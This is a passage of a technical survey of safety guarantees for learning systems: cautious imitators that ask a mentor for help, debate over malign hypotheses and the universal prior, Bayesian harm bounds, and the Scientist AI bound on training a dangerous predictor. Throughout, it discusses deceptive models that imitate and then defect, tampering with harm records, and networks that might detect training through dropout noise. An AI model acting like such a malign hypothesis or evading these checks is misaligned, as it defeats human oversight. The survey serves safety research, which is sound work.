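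Suppose the weights are 60, 30, 8 and 2 percent and $\alpha=0.1$. The second hypothesis stays because 30 is more than a tenth of 90. The third drops out because 8 is less than a tenth of 98, and the fourth because 2 is less than a tenth of 100. If the first hypothesis gives actions A and B probabilities of 70 and 30 percent, and the second gives each 50 percent, the imitator does A with probability 50 percent, does B with probability 30 percent and asks with probability 20 percent. If the two hypotheses each give probability 100 percent to a different action, the imitator always asks.

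The guarantee depends on the true hypothesis staying in the leading set. The true hypothesis can lose weight when the demonstrator happens to do several unlikely things. However, the reciprocal of its weight never rises on average, and a positive quantity with this property has probability at most $\delta$ of ever reaching $1/\delta$ times its starting value. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the weight of the true hypothesis therefore never falls below $\delta w_{\text{true}}$, which keeps it in the leading set forever if $\alpha=\delta w_{\text{true}}$.

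As long as the true hypothesis is in the set, the minimum probability for any action cannot exceed the demonstrator's own probability of choosing it. The imitator therefore never does anything the demonstrator would never do, however much weight the malign hypotheses have. In the accountant example, it would ask before sending the money.

A malign hypothesis can still influence the choice between acceptable actions. Suppose the demonstrator would pick A or B with equal probability, and a malign hypothesis in the set is certain of B. The imitator does B half the time and otherwise asks, and the demonstrator picks B in half of those cases, so the total probability of B rises from 50 to 75 percent. In general, if the imitator asks with probability $\theta$, no action becomes more than $1+\theta$ times as likely as under the demonstrator. A malign hypothesis can therefore make an action more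 likely in this way only if the imitator sometimes asks, and the answers tend to reduce that hypothesis's weight.

Cohen and colleagues prove a limit on how much the imitator asks. If $\theta_t$ is its probability of asking at step $t$ and $|A|$ is the number of possible actions, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\theta_t^3\Big]\le\frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\Big(\frac{24}{w_{\text{true}}}+12\Big).$$

The sum would be infinite if the imitator kept asking 10 percent of the time, so the questions must become rare. Together with the factor $1+\theta$, this implies that the KL divergence between events under the imitator and events under the demonstrator grows no faster than $t^{2/3}$ over $t$ steps, so the divergence per step goes to zero. A final theorem bounds the probability of any bad event under the imitator, and the bound goes to zero as the event becomes less likely under the demonstrator.

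The constants in these theorems are enormous. Since $\alpha$ must be smaller than $w_{\text{true}}$, the bound on questions grows at least like $1/w_{\text{true}}^4$, which is more than $10^{120}$ for a demonstrator with a weight of $2^{-100}$. Cohen and colleagues do not know whether a better rate is possible. They suggest starting with a long run of questions, which would often make the weight of the true hypothesis much larger before the imitator begins to act.

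The results also require the world to respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it. This would fail if clients treated a message differently after learning that a program wrote it. Realizability must hold too, meaning that the demonstrator's exact policy is in the class, and the user must know roughly how much weight that policy has to set $\alpha$. In the post announcing the result, michaelcohen (Michael Cohen) notes that the imitator can at least be larger than the person it models, so it avoids the problem of a model that has to contain itself. But according to the paper, there will always be some mismatch between any computational model and a real demonstrator.

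### A travel agency with fussy clients

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on a simulated travel agency. An employee recommends restaurants to three clients and makes four yes-or-no choices each time, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. For each client and each choice, the employee says yes with a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. This gives $3^{12}$, or 531,441, hypotheses about the employee, all with equal prior weight. A client quits once some other set of probabilities makes the recommendations at least 100 times as likely as the set the client wants does.

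With $\alpha=10^{-14}$, the imitator asked an average of 487 questions per run over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, and no client quit. Only three in eight steps call for a recommendation, so it asked at about 4 percent of those steps. At step 1,000 of one run, the leading hypothesis gave one combination of choices a probability of 22 percent, while others in the set gave it between 11 and 44 percent. The imitator used the lowest value, 11 percent.

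These runs went far better than the theorems guarantee. For this value of $\alpha$, the bound on the sum of $\theta_t^3$ is about $2\times10^{50}$, far too large to constrain a run of 32,768 steps. The theorem on bad events gives a limit below 1 only for events whose probability under the employee is less than about $10^{-2.7\times10^{19}}$. By contrast, the chance that the true hypothesis ever leaves the leading set is at most about five in a billion. The theory therefore gives a strong guarantee against actions the employee would never take, but practically no guarantee if the employee is merely very unlikely to take them.

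The test also leaves out the hard part of the safety problem, because the true employee was in the hypothesis class by construction and none of the hypotheses imitated the employee for a while and then switched to something else.

### How many questions malign hypotheses cost

In the discussion of michaelcohen's post, alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised a hard case for the number of questions the learner must ask. Suppose there are $N$ equally likely hypotheses about a deterministic person, one of them true, and $N$ decisions to make. On one unknown decision, all the false hypotheses recommend the same catastrophe. On each of the others, a different false hypothesis disagrees with all the rest. Every decision therefore splits the hypotheses one against $N-1$, and the learner cannot tell whether the lone dissenter is the true one. It has to ask every time, which takes about $1/w_{\text{true}}$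 questions, where $w_{\text{true}}$ is the weight of the true hypothesis. Christiano guessed that a realistic value for this weight might be below $2^{-10^{14}}$.

Kosoy replied with an algorithm whose number of queries depends mainly on the prior ratio. It assumes two actions, 0 and 1, and deterministic hypotheses. The designer must know an upper bound on $w_{\text{mal}}$, the total weight of the malign hypotheses, and a lower bound on $w_{\text{true}}$. The learner first discards every hypothesis whose weight is below $w_{\text{true}}$. At each step, it adds up the prior weights of the surviving hypotheses that predict 0 and of those that predict 1. If one side leads by more than $w_{\text{mal}}$, or all surviving hypotheses agree, the learner takes the predicted action. Otherwise, it asks for help and eliminates every hypothesis that was wrong.

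If one side leads by more than $w_{\text{mal}}$, the learner acts exactly as it would without the malign hypotheses. A unanimous vote is safe because it includes the true hypothesis.

While the surviving hypotheses have far more total weight than $w_{\text{mal}}$, the learner asks only when the two sides are almost equal. Each answer then eliminates about half the weight, so this stage takes about $\log_2(1/w_{\text{mal}})$ questions. After that, each question eliminates at least one hypothesis, and at most about $w_{\text{mal}}/w_{\text{true}}$ of them remain. The total is roughly

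$$\log_2\frac{1}{w_{\text{mal}}}+\frac{w_{\text{mal}}}{w_{\text{true}}}.$$

With $w_{\text{mal}}=2^{-90}$ and $w_{\text{true}}=2^{-100}$, the learner needs about 90 + 1,024 questions. Christiano agreed that this settled the number of questions for people who act deterministically. For people who act partly at random, he expected the number to be something like the square of the ratio $w_{\text{mal}}/w_{\text{true}}$.

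Kosoy also assumed that a learner without malign hypotheses is safe. In an earlier comment, Kosoy had pointed out that a related assumption had a weakness, because a sequence of actions could be dangerous even if each came from a different harmless hypothesis. Christiano also asked whether waiting for an answer is always safe, since many well-behaved systems might stop to ask at the same moment.

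The main disagreement was about the size of the ratio. Christiano gave significant probability to a ratio of $2^{100}$ or more, which would mean about $10^{30}$ questions. At one question a second, that would take about $4\times10^{22}$ years. If a realistic model takes a trillion bits to describe, a difference of 100 bits is one part in ten billion. Christiano would be surprised if the intended model and the shortest malign one were closer than that.

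Cohen expected the malign model to be the longer one, because it has to compute both what the person would do and when to deviate from that. The part that computes the person's behaviour should be a shorter model by itself. Christiano objected that a part of a program can take more bits to describe than the whole. For example, a short program can generate and run a much longer one, so a malign model might be a short program that generates a long and accurate model of the person. Cohen would answer that the honest model could use the same compression. Christiano thinks the central unsolved question is whether it can, and that if it always could, one could use the shortest model without further protection.

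Cohen also argued that a high ratio need not mean many questions. A single malign hypothesis with a million times the weight of the true one leads to only one question, because its first wrong prediction eliminates it. The imitator asks many questions only if many malign hypotheses err at different times. Christiano replied that many such hypotheses would exist, because if one malign model is 100 bits shorter than the true one, adding up to 100 arbitrary bits to it gives about $2^{100}$ variants no longer than the true one.

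Cohen expected many of these variants to err together, because some moments offer far more influence than others. Christiano thought that capable ones would avoid such moments, since the learner is likely to ask for help when many hypotheses disagree with the true one. With two billion malign hypotheses and a billion questions, a learner would still be exposed to roughly the two-billionth-best opportunity for harm. This argument assumes that the hypotheses are good at choosing when to err, which is possible in the worst case. Neither derived the ratio or the pattern of errors from a particular prior, so the dispute about numbers remains open.

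### The malign universal prior

Christiano's concern about the ratio goes back to a 2016 argument about priors that favour short programs. Cohen and Hutter restate this argument and reply to it in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. Some short programs describe a simple universe in which intelligent beings evolve. These beings might guess that someone elsewhere is using such programs to make important predictions. They could then output likely observations from that other world, so that their program counts as a good explanation of its data, and insert a false prediction when it would serve their interests.

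An honest explanation has to specify both the laws of our universe and where in it the data come from, and the location may take many bits. Christiano suggested that the beings' hypothesis could save some of these bits, because beings who want influence would concentrate on important places they could exploit. Kosoy accepted in the 2021 discussion that a malign hypothesis might make the description of the location much shorter.

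Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings must also find the right place by choosing from some distribution over important places. A hypothesis that samples directly from the same distribution, without any beings, should be shorter still, and it serves no one's interests. They add that if the hypothesis with the beings were really shorter, we ought to believe it as an account of our own observations. The reply is convincing if the distribution can be stated directly in fewer bits than the laws of a simple universe whose inhabitants would work it out. This again depends on whether the whole program can be shorter than one of its parts.

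### Bounding harm under the unknown true hypothesis

The leading set can also serve to check another agent's actions. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, consider hypotheses about how the world works, each of which gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm. Where the imitator takes the minimum probability of an action, their bound takes the maximum probability of harm. If $\alpha<\delta w_{\text{true}}$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, at every step and for every proposed action,

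$$\Pr[\text{harm}\mid\text{true hypothesis}]\le\max_{i\,\in\,\text{leading set}}\Pr[\text{harm}\mid\text{hypothesis }i].$$

The proof takes one line once we know that the true hypothesis stays in the set. A system can use the bound by blocking any action for which the right side exceeds some limit. The observations need not be independent or come from a fixed distribution. For independent data, Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler version that needs no $\alpha$. It uses the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior weight and predicted harm, whose prediction is eventually at least as high as the true probability of harm. The theorem does not specify how much data this requires.

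They tested the bounds on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, which explodes if a single payout exceeds a threshold. A hidden list of ten binary digits determines the average payouts, so there are 1,024 hypotheses. When $\alpha$ was close to 1, the check rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. When $\alpha$ was close to 0, the check blocked almost every action and the agent earned little. At intermediate values, the check did about as well as one that used the ordinary posterior average. At 95 percent confidence, the theorem requires $\alpha$ to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. This is at the cautious end, so the agent gives up much of its reward to get the guarantee, even in a small problem where realizability holds.

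A malign hypothesis cannot make a dangerous action look safe here as long as the true hypothesis is in the set. But any mistaken hypothesis that fits the data, malign or not, can make a safe action look dangerous. Bengio and colleagues list this excess of caution among their open problems.

One example closely resembles the problem of deception. One hypothesis predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when the system records harm. The two agree as long as the recording works, so no amount of ordinary data can separate them. With a small enough $\alpha$, both will probably stay in the leading set. If tampering with the record counts as harm under the first hypothesis, the check can block the first attempt to tamper. The method works despite the ambiguity because it never has to choose between hypotheses that fit the data equally well.

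### Other learners with a mentor

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) replaces the prior over hypotheses with a measure of similarity between situations. In each round, an action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities over all rounds. Small risks add up, so an agent that is 99.9 percent safe in each of 1,000 rounds has only a 37 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether.

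Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, an algorithm must either keep asking for help at a constant rate or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. To avoid this, they assume that if the mentor considers an action safe in one situation, it is probably also safe in similar ones. Under this assumption, an agent that may ask for help can learn any class of policies that is learnable when no catastrophe is possible, and its total extra risk compared with the mentor goes to zero as the number of rounds grows. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes the basic rule, which is that the agent acts normally when its current state is close to states where it has already asked a relevant question, and asks otherwise.

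The similarity assumption has much the same role as realizability. It would fail if the measure counted a harmless program as close to one that differs only by a few malicious characters. The designer therefore needs a similarity measure that reflects what matters for safety.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) apply the idea to an agent that maximises reward in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*. Actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for a reward of $-L$, where $L$ is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent could gain little from an unfamiliar plan but lose a great deal. It hands control to a mentor whenever the expected value of its best plan falls to $-1$ or below. With $L=1{,}000$, a 0.2 percent chance of permanent loss is enough to trigger the handover. They prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor almost all the time, and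 that its own planning never causes a sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has caused one.

The agent also gives mentors control at random times so that it can learn from them. It does this less often over time, but the decline is slow. If the agent discounts future rewards by 1 percent per step, then under the schedule in the capability theorem, mentors are still in control about 70 percent of the time after a million steps and about a quarter of the time after a billion.

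### From a weighted set to one network

All the Bayesian methods keep many hypotheses and compare them, whereas gradient descent produces one network. Hubinger at first objected that the imitation theorem assumed the problem away, but withdrew this after Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, pointed out that the Bayesian updating represents the training process. Hubinger still objected that gradient descent is more like picking the single hypothesis with the highest posterior weight. If that hypothesis is malign, there is no other hypothesis to disagree with it, so the system never asks for help.

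Kosoy suggested training several networks from different random starting points and acting only where they agree. Suppose each of ten training runs has a 50 percent chance of producing a deceptive network. The chance that all ten networks are deceptive is about one in a thousand if the runs are independent, but still 50 percent if they always produce the same kind of network. Hubinger expected strong correlation between runs, and cited evidence that differences between them shrink as networks grow. Language models fine-tuned on the same data sometimes generalize quite differently, which gives some reason for hope, but nobody has measured the correlation for deception. Christiano added that the amount of computation could also be a problem, because if the system has to run as many models as the prior ratio, a ratio of a thousand would require a thousand times the computation.

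Another approach is to train one network to reproduce the whole mixture's predictions. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, studies how such a network's errors affect an agent that relies on it. Suppose the network's total log loss exceeds the mixture's by $\eta$ bits on average over environments drawn from the prior. As with Kosoy's artificial environments, a guarantee for one environment of weight $w$ requires dividing by $w$, so the errors there can be of order $\eta/w$. If $\eta$ is a millionth of a bit and $w=2^{-30}$, this is about 1,000, enough for hundreds of completely wrong predictions. Suwandi proves that errors of order $\eta/w$ can occur for infinitely many environments in one universal mixture. The errors can be larger still if the agent takes actions that were rare in training.

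The cautious imitator needs the separate probabilities from each leading hypothesis, so even a perfect copy of the mixture's predictions would not be enough. A mixture that gives an action a probability of 99.9999 percent might combine many hypotheses that nearly agree, or it might combine a benign hypothesis that gives the action zero probability with a malign one that has a million times its weight. The imitator should act in the first case and ask for help in the second.

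Agents trained by gradient descent can still benefit from asking for help. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* reports experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which agents can learn a goal that matches the intended one only in training. The paper compared several rules for when to request help in unfamiliar situations, and asking consistently improved performance. These agents had learned the wrong goal but were not hiding it. A deceptive network could avoid showing the uncertainty that triggers a request for help. A rule based on one network's own signals therefore lacks the protection that the Bayesian imitator gets from a separate honest hypothesis.

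## A bound on the chance of training a dangerous predictor

A guarantee for a single trained network has to limit the chance that training produces a dangerous one. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proves such a bound. The probability is over training runs, and the bound accounts for everything the network does after deployment, including its answers to questions unlike any in training.

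The theorem concerns Scientist AI, a design that *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed as a safer alternative to AI agents. LawZero, a Montréal nonprofit whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio, is developing the design.

### A predictor that separates facts from claims

The central component of Scientist AI is a predictor $Q$, which takes a statement $y$ and some context $x$ and returns a probability $Q(y\mid x)$. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives an example in which $y$ is the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and $Q$ returns 5 percent. The training target is a Bayesian posterior $P_n$, obtained by updating a prior over causal models of the world on a fixed dataset of $n$ records.

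The dataset records measurements, outputs of executed programs and proved results as facts. It records everything else as a report that somebody made a claim, for example that the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth accelerates upward. Whether the claim is true is an unobserved variable, and the predictor has to give it a probability. Bengio and colleagues expect that a model trained to explain human statements, instead of continuing them, will not pick up the goals and deceptions in those statements. They give requirements for labelling records this way but not a finished algorithm. Their predictor does not start from a pretrained language model, so the theorem does not apply to current chatbots.

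A guardrail, which is software around the predictor, decides whether to release each answer. It queries the predictor for the probability of a harmful event $H$, which the designers specify, both if it releases the answer and if it withholds it. It converts both probabilities to log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a threshold $\alpha$. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would yield at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor gives a 55 percent chance that it would, and a 30 percent chance that giving the user this estimate would cause harm. If the chance of harm without the answer were 1 percent, releasing it would raise the log-odds from −4.60 to −0.85, and a guardrail with $\alpha=0.1$ would block it.

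### Training that never rewards consequences

A predictor can become more accurate by influencing the events it predicts. LawZero compares this to a footballer who plays for Brazil, predicts that Brazil will lose, and then throws the game. Bengio and colleagues therefore require training to be consequence-invariant, meaning that no part of it may reward or select a predictor for the effects of its answers. This rules out both reinforcement learning from users' reactions and choosing between saved versions of a network by their performance in deployment. The predictor may still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers, since training scores those forecasts by how well they match $P_n$, not by whether the effects are welcome.

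They also give a formal definition based on symmetry. Training is consequence-invariant if, for any way of swapping possible futures that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged, it treats every predictor and its swapped counterpart alike. For example, suppose a counter moves one step left or right each turn, and the released prediction influences the direction. A predictor could steer the counter to +5 by predicting "right" whenever it is below 5 and "left" whenever it is above. But a predictor that is unchanged by swapping left and right must push the counter towards −5 on one side of 0 as strongly as towards +5 on the other, so it cannot reliably reach either target from every starting point. It could still steer the counter to 0, because the swap leaves 0 in place.

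Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement is strong and hard to test from outside. Ordinary neural networks probably meet it only roughly, because a network's answers to similarly worded questions tend to change together during training, and swapping two futures changes the wording of the questions about them.

### Dangerous predictors and loss bands

The definition of danger compares deploying a predictor behind its guardrail with never answering at all. The excess risk of $Q$ is

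$$a_H(Q)=\Big[\operatorname{logit}P_n(H\mid\text{deploy }Q\text{ with guardrail})-\operatorname{logit}P_n(H\mid\text{never answer})\Big]_+,$$

where $\operatorname{logit}$ means log-odds and the subscript replaces negative values by zero. A predictor is dangerous if $a_H(Q)$ exceeds a threshold $A_{\text{safe}}$ that the designers choose. With $A_{\text{safe}}=\ln 2$, deployment may at most double the odds of $H$. This allows an increase from one in a million to two in a million, or from 10 percent to 18 percent.

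Under this definition, a predictor is dangerous if its deployment makes $H$ sufficiently more likely, whether it pursues a hostile goal or makes mistakes that happen to have the same effect. This avoids the problem of recognising motives, but someone still has to specify $H$. Bengio and colleagues remark that a definition of harm able to withstand optimization pressure might by itself solve the alignment problem.

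Let $\mathcal A$ be the set of dangerous predictors and $\nu_t$ the distribution of predictors after $t$ steps of training, so that $\nu_0$ is the initialization distribution. The training loss is zero only for a predictor that matches $P_n$ exactly. Divide the range of possible losses into narrow bands of equal width. Two numbers then describe how common dangerous predictors are:

- $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band at initialization.
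- $C_{\text{bad}}$ is a limit on how much training can multiply that fraction within a band, so that $\nu_t(\mathcal A\mid B)\le C_{\text{bad}}\,\nu_0(\mathcal A\mid B)$ for every band $B$ and every step $t$.

The theorem states that the probability of a dangerous predictor is at most $C_{\text{bad}}R_{\text{shell}}$ at every step. To prove it, add up the contributions of the bands:

$$\nu_t(\mathcal A)=\sum_B\nu_t(B)\,\nu_t(\mathcal A\mid B)\le\sum_B\nu_t(B)\,C_{\text{bad}}\,\nu_0(\mathcal A\mid B)\le C_{\text{bad}}R_{\text{shell}}.$$

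The first inequality follows from the definition of $C_{\text{bad}}$. The second uses the definition of $R_{\text{shell}}$ and the fact that the probabilities $\nu_t(B)$ add up to 1.

Suppose that at initialization one in 10,000 predictors in a high-loss band is dangerous, compared with one in a million in a low-loss band, and that training multiplies either fraction by at most 50. The theorem then bounds the chance of training a dangerous predictor at 0.5 percent. If 99 percent of training runs end in the low-loss band and the rest in the high-loss band, weighting each band's bound by its share of runs and adding the results gives about 0.01 percent. The paper's appendix contains a finer bound that treats the bands separately in this way.

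The transfer inequality was almost useless for training from scratch because predicting well at all is so improbable. Working within bands removes that improbability and leaves only the comparison between dangerous and harmless predictors with the same loss. $C_{\text{bad}}$ corresponds to the density term in Scherlis and Belrose's formula, because it measures how much more strongly training concentrates on the dangerous predictors in a band than on the band as a whole.

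The proof uses nothing about honesty, guardrails or consequence-invariance, so the same inequality would hold for the set of predictors that are good at chess. Any safety guarantee therefore depends on the claim that $C_{\text{bad}}$ and $R_{\text{shell}}$ are small, and the bound is vacuous unless $C_{\text{bad}}$ is below $1/R_{\text{shell}}$. The theorem also assumes that training never reaches a predictor that initialization could not have produced. This assumption can fail when some weights start at exactly zero, which is common practice, but random starting values would fix it.

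### The argument that both numbers are small

Bengio had already argued in a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, that agentic predictors occupy an exponentially small volume among all predictors. The 2026 paper applies this idea to each loss band. It considers harms that usually require many mistakes, such as a system escaping human oversight or gathering resources over a long period. To cause such a harm, a predictor has to underestimate the danger repeatedly, in ways that keep the same plan going. Predictors in the same band disagree with $P_n$ by about the same total amount, but they can spread that disagreement over possible questions in a vast number of ways, few of which help the plan.

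An idealised calculation in the appendix treats a predictor's errors as a vector of fixed length and random direction, with one dimension for each question. If $m$ of the $d$ questions are critical for the harm, they account on average for a share $m/d$ of the vector's squared length. With a million questions, 10,000 of them critical, the average share is 1 percent. The chance that the share reaches 2 percent is at most about $10^{-850}$, and the chance that it reaches 10 percent is at most about $10^{-31{,}000}$.

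For $C_{\text{bad}}$, Bengio and colleagues argue that finding such a rare pattern requires a signal that grows stronger as the search gets closer, and that consequence-invariant training contains no such signal. Training could still favour dangerous predictors by accident if something the optimizer responds to, such as gradient size, is correlated with danger. They write this enrichment as a factor of at most $e^K$ and expect $K$ to grow with $m$, not with the much larger $d$.

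That may not be enough. If $K$ equalled $m$ in the example, the factor would be $e^{10{,}000}$, or about $10^{4{,}300}$, which would more than cancel $10^{-850}$ but not $10^{-31{,}000}$. The conclusion therefore depends on how strongly a predictor's errors must concentrate on the critical questions to cause harm, which the paper does not estimate for any real system.

Errors in a real network also do not point in random directions. A network has far fewer weights than there are possible questions, so changing one weight changes many answers at once. Bengio and colleagues note that their estimate can fail if dangerous errors lie along directions in which a network can change a lot with little effect on its loss.

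### Ten thousand errors or one rule

Their main illustration is a predictor that serves as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Let $H$ be severe psychological harm to many users who were healthy at the start. Bengio and colleagues suppose that this takes 100 wrongly approved replies for each of 100 users, or 10,000 errors. If 1 percent of the predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all of them is

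$$0.01^{10{,}000}=10^{-20{,}000}.$$

They point out that the 1 percent figure is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. Without independence, the calculation gives almost no information. If each error occurs in 1 percent of predictors, the fraction that make all 10,000 errors can be anything from zero to 1 percent, depending on how much the errors overlap.

A single rule could produce all the errors. "Treat every reply from this chatbot as harmless" is 47 characters long, and 500 bits can hold about 62. Under a description-length prior, adding a 500-bit rule to a predictor divides its weight by $2^{500}$, leaving about $3\times10^{-151}$ of the original. That is still tiny, but it is about $10^{19{,}849}$ times the figure for independent errors.

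Enrichment of $10^{150}$ would offset nearly all of it, and training can produce factors of that size. Scherlis and Belrose roughly estimate that random initialization would produce a network that behaves like Pythia 31M about once in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$ tries, yet ordinary training produced one. Comparing networks with the same loss should cancel most of that factor, but if even a millionth of the exponent remained, the enrichment would still be $10^{360}$.

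A network can also learn such a rule without any training signal about consequences. If most chatbot replies are harmless, treating all of them as harmless is a good first approximation, and the network may well learn it before it learns the exceptions.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, emphasises that the training objective directly penalises the errors that serious harm would require. That penalty can be very small. Bengio and colleagues require training to give safety questions some minimum share of the weight. If that share is 10 percent, spread evenly over a billion questions, and each of the 10,000 errors adds 10 nats to the loss on its question, together they raise the average loss by only 0.00001 nats. The argument must therefore rely mainly on the rarity of dangerous predictors within a band.

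### A guardrail that never objects

The theorem covers every step of training, including step zero, where it bounds the possibly large fraction of untrained networks that would be dangerous if deployed.

The guardrail blocks an answer only if the predictor estimates more harm from releasing it than from withholding it. An untrained network that gives every statement a probability of about 50 percent estimates almost the same harm in both cases, so the guardrail blocks nothing. This is harmless if the network only answers users' questions, because its answers contain no information. But if it supervises a chatbot that would cause serious harm without supervision, the untrained network is dangerous. If most networks start out this way, $R_{\text{shell}}$ is close to 1 and the bound is vacuous.

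Bengio and colleagues suggest that initial log-odds near zero would favour safety, because missing a danger would require a low estimated probability of harm. That reasoning works for a guardrail that blocks everything whose estimated probability of harm exceeds a fixed threshold, but not for one that compares two probabilities.

A developer could avoid this problem by deploying only predictors with low loss and leaving the high-loss bands out of the calculation. If safety questions have enough weight in training, a network that does not model the effects of its answers cannot reach a very low loss. But the problem may persist at intermediate losses, because a network is simpler if it does not model those effects. If modelling them takes 10,000 bits, a network that leaves them out has $2^{10{,}000}$ times the prior probability of an otherwise identical one that includes them, under a description-length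 prior. Such networks could make up most of a band whose loss is high enough to include them.

### Harm as the posterior sees it

The excess risk $a_H(Q)$ uses the posterior's probability of harm, not the true probability. If the dataset contains no evidence that some chemical is poisonous, $P_n$ may assign a low probability to its being harmful, and a predictor that helps people make it can count as safe. Bengio and colleagues say that their theorems do not settle whether $P_n$ reflects the relevant hazards. Both these theorems and the earlier Bayesian oracle bound assume realizability, but only the earlier bound limited harm under the true hypothesis. Computing $P_n$ is also intractable for any realistic model of the world, so in practice nobody can check exactly whether a given predictor is dangerous in this sense.

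The definition also leaves open the problem of malign hypotheses. If one held most of the posterior weight, $P_n$ itself would give harm a low probability just before the harm occurred, and a predictor that copied $P_n$ would count as safe. Bengio and colleagues reply that a posterior that models a malicious agent would give the agent's harmful acts a high probability, which would make the guardrail more cautious. This is a good answer for hypotheses that accurately describe a malicious agent, but it does not cover a hypothesis whose own predictions are deliberately false.

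Even a correct posterior could be dangerous behind this guardrail, because small risks can accumulate. Suppose 1,000 answers each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.01, just below the threshold. If these increases add up, they raise the probability of harm from one in a million to about 2 percent. The paper therefore assumes separately that the guarded posterior stays within $A_{\text{safe}}$. If it does not, predictors very close to $P_n$ are probably dangerous too, and $R_{\text{shell}}$ is large in the lowest bands.

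With that assumption, Bengio and colleagues give a simpler result for readers who doubt that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small. If training converges to $P_n$, the deployed system becomes as safe as the guarded posterior in the limit. The result requires no assumption about enrichment, but it does not guarantee safety after any particular amount of training.

### Criticism and experiments

Bengio and colleagues concede that neither $R_{\text{shell}}$ nor $C_{\text{bad}}$ can be computed directly in practice. They propose training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones within narrow loss bands. Finding many would refute the claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small, but finding none would not prove it. The low-loss bands are especially hard to study because random initialization almost never lands in them, so they suggest using sampling methods from statistical physics. They report no measurements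 of $R_{\text{shell}}$ or $C_{\text{bad}}$.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum essay about the earlier Bayesian oracle bound, objects that checking the bound's main assumption amounts to solving the safety problem the bound was meant to address. The objection also applies to $C_{\text{bad}}$, since measuring the enrichment directly would require knowing how often training produces dangerous predictors. The objection would be much weaker if someone could bound $C_{\text{bad}}$ from the mechanics of gradient descent without first identifying the dangerous predictors. The essay also argues that no theorem about training can stop people from building an agent around a harmless predictor. The theorem by Bengio and colleagues does not cover the safety of such agents.

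In the online discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a reader disputed the 2025 claim that Scientist AI would have no situational awareness and no persistent goals. The reader expected a powerful predictor to form hypotheses about itself, and thought that errors in its model of the world could act like goals. The 2026 theorem does not depend on the predictor being ignorant of itself, because the design requires it to predict the effects of its own answers. The objection about errors is still relevant, because errors that act like a goal are the kind of coordinated pattern that $R_{\text{shell}}$ has to count. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* argues more broadly that the design would have the same alignment failures as agents.

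Experiments so far relate to the argument only indirectly. Researchers at LawZero studied whether language models can recognise dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, and random noise in their internal activations. Developers often use dropout only during training, so the researchers discuss whether a model could use it to detect that it is in training, regardless of the input text. This matters here because Bengio and colleagues suggest adding noise during training as a possible way to reduce $C_{\text{bad}}$, and a network that could recognise the noise could behave differently without it.

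*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tests a property that Scientist AI's training is meant to produce. A consistent predictor should give the same probability whether it answers directly or reasons through possible explanations. Suppose it gives an 80 percent probability that a news source is careful, and thinks a claim is 90 percent likely to be true if the source is careful and 50 percent if it is careless. Its direct answer should then be 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82 percent. Potash asked seven current language models for such probabilities in separate conversations. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had no training of LawZero's kind, yet their direct answers differed from the calculated ones by less than 2 percentage points on average. Three other models showed larger inconsistencies that persisted when Potash reworded the questions.

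In the safety argument, Bengio and colleagues expect consistency requirements to expose a predictor that gives plausible explanations for false conclusions. In Potash's data, inconsistent answers tended to be less accurate for every model. But when a model's two answers nearly agreed, its direct answer was still off by an average of 0.21 to 0.41 in log-odds, depending on the model, which is about 5 to 10 percentage points for probabilities near one half. A consistency check misses errors that shift both answers in the same direction, such as those of a predictor that consistently underestimated harm.
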